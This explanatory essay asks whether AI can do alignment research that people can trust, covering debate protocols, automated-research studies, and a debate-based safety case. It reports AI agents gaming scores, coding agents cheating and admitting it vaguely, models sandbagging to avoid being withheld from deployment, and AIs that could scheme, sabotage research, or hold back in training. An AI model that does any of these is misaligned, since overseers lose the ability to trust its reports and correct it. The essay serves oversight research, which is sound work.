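### Refrigerators, red lines and missing requirements

Judges can also fail because they don't know what to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to this problem. He expects that if he researched a household product in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find defects that matter to him and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice these defects when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had little reason to remove them. He expects AI-generated alignment research to have the same sort of defects.

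A commenter had the opposite experience. Learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features that the commenter had never noticed. Wentworth thought his view was testable, but that testing it would take a deep investigation of many different things. This disagreement about household goods is also unresolved, even though people can take the products apart.

Wentworth gave a different example to show that even failure may not reveal who did bad work. A hundred people each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. The product fails, and one worker wants to know whether their part was to blame. If each part independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the product will fail about 63% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that any particular part was faulty to only about 1.6%. If a company used a hundred AI-written research results to build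 its next system and the system turned out to be misaligned, the company might learn almost as little about which result it should have rejected.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth uses a comedy sketch to show what can happen when a client doesn't understand the job. The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client takes this to mean that it is possible in principle. At best, an expert in this position guesses what the client needs and ignores the rest of the request. A less scrupulous one could deliver whatever the client will accept. Wentworth thinks that people handing alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position.

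People hire accountants and lawyers whose work they couldn't do themselves, so this kind of ignorance doesn't always stop people from delegating work. But most clients know what they want from an accountant, whereas someone commissioning alignment research may not know which properties would make an AI safe. They could approve a proposal in which every statement is true but the most important requirement is missing. A critic could help by naming that requirement, if it has thought of it and the judge can see why it matters.

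Christiano answered that "recognition is not trivial" and "recognition is as hard as generation" are different claims. A refrigerator with defects that Wentworth would struggle to find shows that checking is not always easy. It would be a counterexample to Christiano's principle only if Wentworth could build a better refrigerator more easily than he could find the defects in this one. Christiano also thought that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. When Wentworth remarked that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing a problem carried a death sentence, Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under the same penalty either.

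A meaningful chance of detecting bad work may well be enough for training, where an AI submits work many times and developers can make bad work earn less on average than good work. It isn't enough for a decision that a company can get wrong only once. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) argued that a single property that people need for their survival and can't easily verify would prevent them from outsourcing the alignment of an AI system, even if everything else were easy to check. He still gave a significant probability to people successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, but he doesn't expect it to usually work.

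The two agree more on what people should do in the meantime. Christiano thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. One of his reasons was that people who are good at alignment are more likely to know what to look for when they judge an AI's work.

Other fields will have similar trouble, which is some consolation. Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that problems with evaluation could also slow the automation of research that makes AI more capable. If these problems hold up valuable automation everywhere, companies will put a lot of effort into solving them. But he warned that mistakes may matter less in other fields, and that solutions from the rest of science could arrive after AI progress has sped up, too late to be much use to alignment researchers.

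### The dispute over cryptography

Wentworth thinks evaluation is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because researchers there have found precise definitions that capture what they care about. Alignment has no such definitions for its central concepts. Christiano replied that people can recognise a good definition much more easily than they can come up with one, so AIs could help come up with definitions as well.

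Wei Dai, a computer engineer with experience in cryptography, expected convincing others of an alignment proposal to be too easy, not too hard as in Leike's argument. He worried more about people accepting bad proposals than rejecting good ones, because the histories of philosophy and cryptography suggested to him that people readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. He thought formal proofs would not help much, because people would still need an informal argument that the formal definitions match what they care about. For example, a proof that a cipher is secure might assume that an attacker sees only the encrypted messages, when a real attacker can also measure how long the computer takes to produce them.

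Dai asked how people who learned to distrust their first impression and kept looking for counterarguments would know when it was safe to stop and run the AI.

Christiano thought there was "basically no question" that recognising a good cryptosystem is easier than inventing one, and he thought the same of attacks on cryptosystems and of arguments that a formal definition leaves something out. People often make mistakes in all of these, but that doesn't make judging as hard as inventing. He added that many of Dai's examples from cryptography had fairly obvious gaps or possible improvements. With cheap AI labour, people would have had good reason to look for something better.

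Dai replied with the example of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Cryptographers could design it only after people had learned which attacks a cipher must withstand, such as differential cryptanalysis, which studies how changes to a message alter its encrypted form. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps 10% as much time as learning how to recognise a good cipher. If so, an AI that did all the design work but left people to work out how to judge ciphers would have saved only about 9% of the total time. People still cannot prove that AES is secure. Dai suggested that if they learned how to recognise a truly secure cipher, finding one would be trivial compared with all the earlier work.

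Dai and Christiano are counting different work. Christiano compares the effort of judging a cipher, an attack or a definition with the effort of inventing it. Dai also counts the decades cryptographers spent learning to judge. Christiano's reply about attacks and definitions partly answers Dai, because cryptographers learned to judge ciphers by inventing attacks and definitions, and AIs could have proposed those too. People would then have become better judges while judging them. Dai's question about when to stop is harder to answer. Cryptographers trust AES largely because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, which took years and relied on everyone being able to tell whether an attack had succeeded.

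Dai thought that cryptography is easier than alignment, and that philosophy might be a better comparison. People can tell whether an attack on a cipher has recovered the secret, but philosophers can disagree for centuries about whether an objection succeeds.

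## Which alignment research can be tested, and which can only be argued about?

People can check some alignment research about as decisively as an attack on a cipher, but they can only argue about the rest, as philosophers do. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

The easiest research to judge is what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up", where people only have to see whether a score improved. AI companies do a lot of this when they train models to predict text more accurately. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, people ask vaguer questions, like whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the other data. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering these, because they can run more experiments and check the mathematics. In conceptual research they can do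 neither, so they have to think about a claim and argue over it without ever seeing the answer. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements often last.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | See whether a score improved | Making a model lie to users or flatter them less often on a standard test |
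| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Working out how a model computes its answers; studying how its behaviour carries over to new tasks |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue | Describing dangers that nobody can test for yet; choosing an overall strategy; arguing that a new system is safe |

Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and compare its predictions with observations. He classifies research by how people can check its claims, regardless of how much deep thought went into producing them.

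The check also has to be possible before people rely on the claim, so the same idea can count as conceptual at one time and empirical at another. Carlsmith classes the 2018 papers that proposed debate and recursive reward modelling as mainly conceptual, because researchers could not yet test the proposals properly. He thinks they would have been empirical research if AIs had been good enough to test them on then.

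Formal proofs are the easiest kind of research to check. AIs have solved long-standing mathematical problems with proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI or even follow its argument. If AIs could express important questions about alignment as theorems, people could check the answers in the same way. But as Dai pointed out, people would still have to decide whether a theorem captures what they care about. Carlsmith considers this part of formal alignment work conceptual and thinks it is often the main contribution.

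### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, classifies individual tasks instead of whole pieces of research. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

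Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although they would struggle to write exact rules for doing so. The institute's researchers worry about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically flawed.

Empirical research contains such tasks too. Suppose an AI tests another model by trying to provoke it into misbehaving, and counts how often it succeeds. The count is easy to check, but the AI also has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a realistic situation and interpret what the model did. The AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal the test to the model. The count would then be correct but poor evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

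The institute's researchers think alignment research involves more fuzzy judgement than research on making AI more capable does. Developers can measure most of the abilities they want, but they cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful AI.

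Scientists in established fields have made this kind of mistake too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas, and nothing terrible happened while they were wrong. A company that is wrong about whether its next AI is safe might release it before anyone finds the mistake.

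### What AIs have done where success is measurable

Chen and colleagues kept human judgement out of the main loop in their study of ten alignment failures. For each failure, four AI "librarians" first surveyed earlier research. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and code. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, so that it couldn't make up a justification after seeing the result. Other AIs checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules, which banned training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers.

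The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks per failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raised a model from 60% to 70% would therefore score 0.25, since it closed a quarter of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on any one benchmark, however well it does on the others. They kept one benchmark secret from the agents. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on the secret benchmark. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

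The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on the seven failures for which people had proposed ideas. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is stronger evidence that agents can find promising methods cheaply than that they have better ideas than people.

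The methods may also have had larger side effects than the headline result suggests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the blog version of the study, reports that the models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. All ten methods still passed the check for lost abilities because it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

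Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The monitors may have missed other cases, although the researchers did not think these agents were trying hard to hide their cheating.

Another experiment was closer to the plan of using each AI to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the audit covered only known failures, and the AI could still have others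 that nobody has thought to measure.

Chen and colleagues recognise this problem. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too mild in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than a 30-minute training run. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, even with many automated researchers.

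The agents in Wen and colleagues' study had an even simpler target, which was to improve a model's predictions of which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. According to Anthropic, their best method also scored 0.94 out of 1 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which made it unusually easy to automate.

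Researchers can calculate that measure only when they already have the correct answers, but the research is meant to prepare for questions that people cannot answer reliably. Someone still has to judge whether a method that works for two small models would also work for people supervising an AI far more capable than they are. Anthropic hopes that better methods of this kind could eventually train AIs to evaluate fuzzier work, such as a plan for a research project. But one of the agents' best methods has already failed to improve a production model, which is a much smaller change of setting than the move to fuzzier work.

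### A mistake about neurotransmitters

In the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay, a commenter objected that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal to one another, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would probably have produced the same two numbers. The commenter attributed the difference to a hidden assumption behind one figure, that a chemical has been reabsorbed once it has left the gap between the cells. Somebody had to notice that leaving the gap and being reabsorbed are different events before more data could help.

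The commenter expected some empirical alignment research to have the same flaw, with researchers measuring something other than what they think they are. For example, a test of honesty might instead measure whether a model can tell what the testers want to hear.

Carlsmith agreed that normal science takes a lot of conceptual thinking, but replied that this is different from conceptual research in his sense. If an AI suggested that the chemical leaves the gap before the cells reabsorb it, biologists could probably test that, no matter how much insight the AI had needed to come up with it.

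The commenter was more worried about insights that an AI fails to offer. When an AI names an important idea that a paper is missing, people can usually check whether it is right, but when it says the paper looks good, that is as hard to verify as a claim that a program has no security holes. Another participant suggested settling for an AI that raises the problems it knows about and isn't much worse than human researchers at finding important ones.

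Carlsmith answered that every field has this problem. A company can test the model designs an AI suggests, but can't be sure the AI has suggested the best one it could. The commenter largely accepted this, and expected that a training method that failed to produce good conceptual thinking would also fail at normal science. But a company that isn't told about a flaw in its safety argument may release a dangerous system, which is worse than losing some efficiency because it wasn't told about a better design.

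The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thought the three kinds of research were a distraction, and that Carlsmith should have used a scale from easy to hard to verify instead. In Byrnes's view, scientists with good judgement can often work out the truth from hints, and the rest are persuaded once the evidence is too strong to deny, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers have no such evidence to settle their arguments, so bad ideas in philosophy can survive indefinitely. Carlsmith accepted the scale but wanted to explain what makes research easy or hard to verify, and he thought experiments and formal methods were among the most important factors. The scale does seem to fit mixed projects better, such as an experiment whose numbers anyone can check but whose meaning is disputed.

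Waiting also makes many things easier to verify. One commenter imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising to reward it if it turned the money into $1 billion. The owner wouldn't need to understand the AI's business decisions, and could wait a year after withdrawing the money to see whether fraud came to light before giving the reward. Much of the economy could work like this, even if nobody gets better at judging an AI's plans in advance. But people have to decide whether an AI's safety plan is good before they find out whether an AI takes over the world.

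### Can people get by without conceptual research?

Some people in the field think conceptual research is almost the only alignment research that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require a good deal more of it. But he is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that they can't test. He thinks they mainly need much more of the empirical work they already do.

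His plan depends heavily on this. If building an alignment MVP took more conceptual research than people could do themselves, they would need help from AIs, and would have to trust those AIs with the same kind of work they wanted the alignment MVP to do.

One argument against Carlsmith's view is that people need to understand a superintelligence extremely well to make it safe, just as engineers need to understand rockets. That understanding might require philosophical progress on what minds and values are. Carlsmith agrees that people, or at least whoever builds the superintelligence, will need deep understanding. But he questions whether much untestable research went into rockets or nuclear reactors, which engineers came to understand very well through experiments and mathematics.

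Rocket engineers could also blow up many rockets while learning. Carlsmith thinks this difference matters less for an alignment MVP, which would be much less powerful than a superintelligence and might have no realistic way to take over. Developers might be able to keep it safe by restricting what it can do, even if they were unsure of its motives.

However, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worry about a problem that restrictions would not solve. An AI with no hidden aims and no access to the outside world could still produce a convincing but mistaken argument that its successor is safe. The researchers' paper assumes throughout that the AIs are not scheming.

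Carlsmith accepts that any argument for the safety of an alignment MVP is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. He points out that engineers do the same for aircraft and nuclear power stations, and he thinks people may be able to do most of this work themselves. The institute's researchers are less optimistic, partly because different pieces of evidence may share the same hidden mistake. Both sides expect some conceptual work before an alignment MVP, but they disagree about how much there is and how badly people might get it wrong.

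Another participant in the discussion suspected that the plan looked easier than it was because it was unclear which research had to come before the alignment MVP and which could wait. An AI that has to do everything top researchers do must be able to judge whether all the pieces add up to a workable plan. Carlsmith replied that his analysis would not change much if readers assumed an AI that could make and pursue long-term plans. That seems right for most of his argument, but his optimism about conceptual work becomes harder to share, because showing that a more capable AI is safe would take a stronger argument.

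### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith also suggests that once AIs can do empirical alignment research as well as top experts, companies could use huge amounts of it to find better ways of judging the conceptual research that people can't avoid.

He distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can study the physics, or find out who wrote the book and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most people do some of both. For AI research, evaluating the work itself could include debate and other forms of scalable oversight. Automated researchers could invent and test many new versions of these methods. For instance, they could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how often a judge with AI help finds them.

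Evaluating the process means finding out whether an AI that does good work on tasks people can check will also do good work on tasks they can't. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and use its results on level 2 as evidence of how it would do on level 3. They could also study the AI's internal workings for signs that it is trying to mislead them. Carlsmith notes that a scheming AI could deliberately do well on the levels people can check, so people would have to rule out scheming first.

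A commenter thought the physics experiment could fail even with an honest AI. An AI might learn to produce good alignment research, or research that looks good to people. Either AI would pass the tests at levels 1 and 2, where the problems are easy and people are good judges. The two would behave differently only at level 3, where nobody could tell which was which. The commenter expected training to produce the second kind of AI more often.

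Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute make a similar point about training AIs on easier substitutes for the task people care about. For example, people might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design better ones. But they could not measure directly whether that worked unless they could already recognise a better honesty test. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts how AIs generalise or a better way of judging the difficult task itself.

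Scalable oversight might offer a better way to judge alignment research, but Carlsmith is unsure how far it can go. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowdworkers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided it into small questions and listened to AIs debate the relevant points. Alignment experts judging an AI at their own level would be much better placed, which is one reason he aims for an alignment MVP before anything more capable.

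The institute's researchers suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, or on finished research that the AI has never seen. If non-experts with AI help reached the experts' answers, that would be good evidence that the method works on questions its judges couldn't answer unaided. The test is harder to set up for conceptual alignment research, where experts often disagree and there may be no finished result to compare with.

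## How would two AIs debate a research proposal?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game for two AIs and a human judge. Both AIs see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and the judge picks a winner. The judge might be told to choose whichever AI said "the most useful true thing". Neither AI has to defend an answer it thinks is false, and both may give the same answer.

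Applied to a research proposal, the game could go like this:

1. An AI researcher submits a proposal, and the question is whether the company should fund it.
2. One AI, the defender, states the claims that the proposal depends on.
3. The other AI, the critic, attacks the claim it considers weakest.
4. The defender supports that claim with smaller claims, and the critic picks one of those to attack. They repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can assess directly.
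5. The judge rules on that last claim, and the ruling decides the whole debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the narrowing with the question of where to go on holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate early could choose wrongly, so it continues until one AI expects that nothing more it says would change the judge's mind. If the first AI gives up on Alaska and suggests Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska.

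The debate can be short because the two AIs follow a single line of argument out of a huge number of possible ones, instead of listing everything relevant to the choice. Irving and colleagues compared this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on every way the game could continue, but one game between two strong players is still evidence about which moves were good.

Narrowing works best when the smaller claims add up exactly to the larger one. Suppose the defender claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The critic asks for the number up to 500. If the defender correctly answers 95, it is committed to 75 primes between 501 and 1,000, where there are only 73, and the critic attacks that half. After about ten halvings, they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, so the judge only has to do some addition and check that number.

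Research evidence is usually messy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent whose social science paper relies on a statistical assumption. Suppose the judge will accept the assumption if more than half of the published papers in the area are correct and support it. The defender says that two thirds meet this standard. If no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers the defender is counting on must be wrong or irrelevant, so a critic who checks eight of those papers at random will find a bad one about 90% of the time.

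If the defender had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let the critic win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. They think people should be suspicious of such arguments anyway when every step relies on fuzzy human judgement.

### Why a false claim should be harder to defend

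Debate rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The prime number example shows why this might be true. A defender who gives the wrong total can choose which half contains the error but can't remove it, so the critic can trace it to a single number. An honest defender can let the critic attack any part of its answer. If training makes both AIs better at the game, a lying defender has to prepare for more and more possible questions, while the critic still needs only one question that exposes the lie.

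This assumes that the critic can find the error, but sometimes it can't, even when both AIs know there is one. It also assumes that the judge will recognise the error. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. If the judge already believes a false claim, the critic's best reply may depend on something that both AIs accept but the judge doesn't.

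Letting the critic win by exposing one flaw can also be unfair to a proposal that rests on several pieces of evidence, none of which is convincing alone. Irving and colleagues suggested requiring the AIs to state their confidence in each point, so that the critic can attack a weak point only if the defender has overstated its confidence in that point.

Sometimes neither AI knows the answer. The judge should then reward an AI that admits this and successfully argues that the question is too hard to settle. That may be the right verdict for many research proposals, but debate would be useless if it always ended this way. People would notice if the AIs always said they didn't know, but they might miss a particular debate in which an AI should have said so and its opponent failed to point this out.

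### Training the AI or advising a person

A company can use the judge's verdict as a reward in training. In the original design, the AIs don't need to debate after training. They answer directly, having learned that false answers tend to lose debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is a recent example, and leaves fuzzy tasks without an automatic score to future work.

The other use is to give the transcript to someone deciding what to fund or deploy. That person may be unable to undo a wrong decision, but they can disregard the verdict, ask more questions or order an experiment. The transcript could be valuable even if the wrong side won, for example because the critic noticed that a proposed experiment lacked a control group. A debate that narrows to one sub-claim may be a good way to catch a lie in training but still leave out most of what a funder wants to know.

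Julian Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, pointed out that research had mostly tested whether debate makes the supervisor more accurate, when the goal was to train models to be truthful. Training may also require different judges. People can read a few important transcripts themselves, but training needs so many verdicts that another AI will probably have to imitate human judges. This may be risky, given the finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

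### A safety case for an AI researcher

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does AI research inside the company that built it. The safety case is meant to show that the AI isn't secretly sabotaging the research, for example by faking results.

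In this design, the company runs two copies of the AI. One advises staff on which projects to pursue and how to design them, but can't run code. The other does research in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre so that the AI can't build up a plan across several projects.

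The company trains the AI through debate and continues this training while the AI is in use. The debates cover both answers and individual steps, for example whether an action was the right next one for the research question. When the AI finishes a paper, a version of the AI trained as a checker debates whether the paper contains any false claims. The company repeats this debate several times and uses the paper only if it passes every time.

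The safety case depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An AI that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the AI is in use.
4. The AI can't cause a disaster with so few errors.

The claim about training could fail because training can reward only what an AI tries. An AI might deliberately avoid a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Its performance would then stop improving, and developers might conclude that it had mastered the game. Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the AI isn't passing up rewards in this way. One idea is to stop training the defender and train the critic further against it. If the defender's reward hardly falls, the critic was probably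 already close to its best, and the defender was probably not holding back. But nobody yet knows how to obtain reliable guarantees, which the team calls a major gap.

The claim about correct answers requires good human input. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over many debates, but shared biases won't. Developers could test judges on mathematics problems with known answers, although good judgement there may not carry over to other subjects. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also warn that "research taste and plans may be hard to defend deductively". An experienced researcher may rightly sense that a project will fail but be unable to break that feeling down into claims a judge could check.

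They concluded that nobody can make a strong safety argument along these lines with current techniques. The case is still useful because it shows which parts are missing.

### Can a company afford mistakes in its research agenda?

Buhl and colleagues restrict the safety case to what Christiano called low-stakes settings, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage before the next round of training. They assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. For example, if an AI takes 1,000 actions while working on a paper and 1% of them are bad, it takes ten bad actions. That is too few to sabotage the paper if sabotage requires 50, but the safety case fails if sabotage requires only three.

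This makes sense for many experiments, since another team can repeat them. But one bad choice in a research agenda can waste all the experiments that follow, however sound they are. Retraining wouldn't fix this until somebody noticed the agenda was wrong, and by then the company might already have built the system the agenda was supposed to make safe.

The copy that advises staff could influence agendas. Buhl and colleagues say it needs a separate safety argument, which would have to address misleading advice and people relying on the AI too much. The research tasks they have in mind are fairly small, equivalent to 5 to 15 days of human work.

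A company can limit the harm from a wrong verdict by funding an agenda for three months alongside rival agendas and deciding in advance which results would end it. A wrong verdict would then waste some chips and time, though losing three months could matter a lot if AI is improving quickly. The same mistake would be far more serious if the agenda were the company's reason for believing that a much more capable model will be safe, because the company could end up trusting an unsafe model.

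### An illustration: training models to admit cheating

The debate below is invented, but the research it mentions is real. An AI proposes that a company spend all of next quarter's alignment compute on training models to admit when they have cheated on a task. It argues that this honesty will carry over to stronger models.

The proposal is tempting because AIs often seem to know that they are cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated after a test contradicted their instructions. In 97% of them, the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognised the contradiction. What the agents then told the user varied widely between models.

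OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of the training. After answering, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, so admitting to cheating earns a reward and carries no penalty.

The defender splits the proposal into five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | How the judge could check it | Can the judge know before deciding? |
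|---|---|---|
| The training raises admissions | Compare trained and untrained copies on tasks where people know which ones cheated | Yes |
| The effect holds on new tasks | Test kinds of cheating that were absent from training | Mostly |
| The measure tracks honesty | Run experiments, after deciding what counts as honesty | Partly |
| The effect survives in a model not yet built | Look for a trend across existing models | No |
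| The money has no better use | Try the alternatives on a small scale and compare their value | No |

The proposal depends on all five claims being true. If the claims are independent and the defender is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

The critic probably won't spend long attacking the claim that training makes models admit bad behaviour more often. OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model and found that it broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. The critic could object that this figure includes cases where the model had nothing to confess. But *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks separately at cases of bad behaviour and reports that, after training, the model was much more likely to say that the behaviour had made it fail an objective. Before training, it had often said it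 was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where models deliberately gave wrong answers because a high score would have stopped their deployment. Some of them admitted the wrong answers without giving the reason. OpenAI could settle the rest of this dispute by running more tests.

The judge can also ask for tests on new tasks. Barak and colleagues measured confessions in situations unlike those used in training. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, and the model then tended to confess to hidden objectives when questioned. If the critic names another kind of cheating, the company can test for that too. The company should also check for side effects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that training models to be consistent generally reduced cheating but made them flatter users more.

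Whether the measure tracks honesty is harder to settle, because more admissions might only show that the model writes more thorough reports. In an online discussion, the OpenAI researchers said they had found no deliberate concealment in the confessions they analysed, even before training, so there may have been little dishonesty for the training to remove. The defender could answer with another OpenAI experiment, in which a model had to write sentences of set lengths and learned to fool a weak grader by putting false word counts after them. The same grader scored the confessions, yet the model came to admit its failures nearly 100% of the time.

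The critic might then bring up the vague admissions in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, where some agents described code that broke their instructions as a "compatibility value". Researchers can count such phrases, but somebody has to decide whether they are honest. The defender could also use "honesty" to mean reporting broken instructions when arguing about measurement, and never deceiving people when arguing about future models. Buhl and colleagues warn that a judge who rules only on the last sub-claim could miss such a change in definition.

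A good critic would probably focus on whether training models to confess would still work on future models. Barak and colleagues expect models to confess because telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. Even if a model could fool the judge half the time, it would do better to confess as long as the judge accepted honest confessions more than half the time. A commenter gave a counterexample. If the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the confession down, then keeping quiet works 99.9% of the time and confessing works 95% of the time. Stronger models can probably cheat more subtly, so the training could work on every current model and fail on a later one.

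The defender might reply that the company can give the judge more computing power and heavily penalise omissions, both of which OpenAI is exploring. The defender could also show that confessions have become more accurate as models have grown. But this kind of evidence tends to be scarcest for the largest models. Africa and Mani ran their experiments five times on each smaller model but only once on each of the largest, because of the cost. Even if the trend were perfect, the judge would have to decide whether the next model will resemble the previous ones, which no experiment can answer in time.

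The defender might retreat to the weaker claim that honesty will carry over to a slightly stronger model. Under the original rules, it would lose for doing so, like the AI that switched to Hawaii. That is reasonable in training, where the aim is to discourage overclaiming. But a research director reading the transcript should welcome the retreat, because the weaker claim may be worth funding.

The critic could also win by naming a better use of the money. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its normal work, so training the persona can't make that work worse. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models directly on beneficial traits, and the improvements spread beyond the subjects used in training. Training of this kind might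 prevent some cheating, whereas confessions only reveal it. To choose between them, the judge has to make a value judgement about how much preventing bad behaviour matters compared with detecting it. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgements from their safety case, and Michael doubts that debate can supply a good training signal for them, partly because people are often mistaken about what they want.

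An AI rewarded for winning will therefore tend to steer the debate towards the last two sub-claims, even if they are true, because no test can prove it wrong about them. The director could instead ask both AIs which small experiment would most change their estimates. They might agree on two weeks of training models of several sizes to confess to subtle kinds of cheating that the judge doesn't know about, before the company commits the whole quarter's compute.

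## What has been proved about debate?

Computer scientists have proved which arguments debate could handle, and how much work it would take, if both AIs followed certain rules and the judge always ruled correctly on small enough questions. These are favourable conditions, and nobody can prove in advance how two AIs would argue about a research proposal.

### What a second AI adds

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that has to decide quickly, in the sense used to define NP. They then worked out which questions this judge could settle with help from AIs.

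Suppose a delivery company wants to know whether any route through 60 towns is shorter than 1,000 miles. If one is, an AI can show it to the judge, who can add up the distances without trusting the AI. In the same way, a single AI can prove a "yes" answer to any question in NP.

Now suppose the AI claims that its route is the shortest possible. There are far too many other routes for the judge to compare, but a second AI can look for a shorter one. If it finds one, the judge only has to compare two lengths. The claim is true if the second AI finds none and would have found a shorter route if one existed. The claim has the form "there is a route such that every other route is at least as long".

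Longer debates can settle claims with more layers. In chess, "White can force a win" means that there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is another move for White, and so on until checkmate. A debate has the same structure: the defender chooses an example for each "there is", and the critic chooses a case for each "for every".

| Who speaks | What the defender needs in order to win | Questions the judge can settle |
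|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge can work out the answer alone | P |
| Defender | There is an x that the judge accepts | NP |
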